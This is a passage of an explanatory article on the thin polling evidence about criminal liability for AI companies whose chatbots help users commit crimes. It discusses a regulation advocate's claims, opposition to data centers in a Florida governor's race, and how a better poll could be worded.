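A search found no recent, sound poll, in Florida or nationally, on whether AI companies should face criminal liability when chatbots help users commit crimes. The available evidence about voters is mostly secondhand. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Atterbury and Leonard that candidates and consultants were "all seeing this stuff in the polling", referring to worries about safety, jobs and superintelligence. He gave no figures in those remarks and has an interest in politicians believing him.

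The governor's race offers some independent support for his view. Opposition to data centers became a major issue, according to Cameron and Commander, and Donalds publicly took a tougher position on them despite millions of dollars in help from the industry's allies. But voters who object to a data center may be thinking about their electricity bills rather than chatbots. A poll question about "holding AI companies accountable" would draw support from people who want very different laws. A more useful poll would tell people what a company had known about the danger and ask them to choose between a lawsuit, a criminal charge and no penalty.
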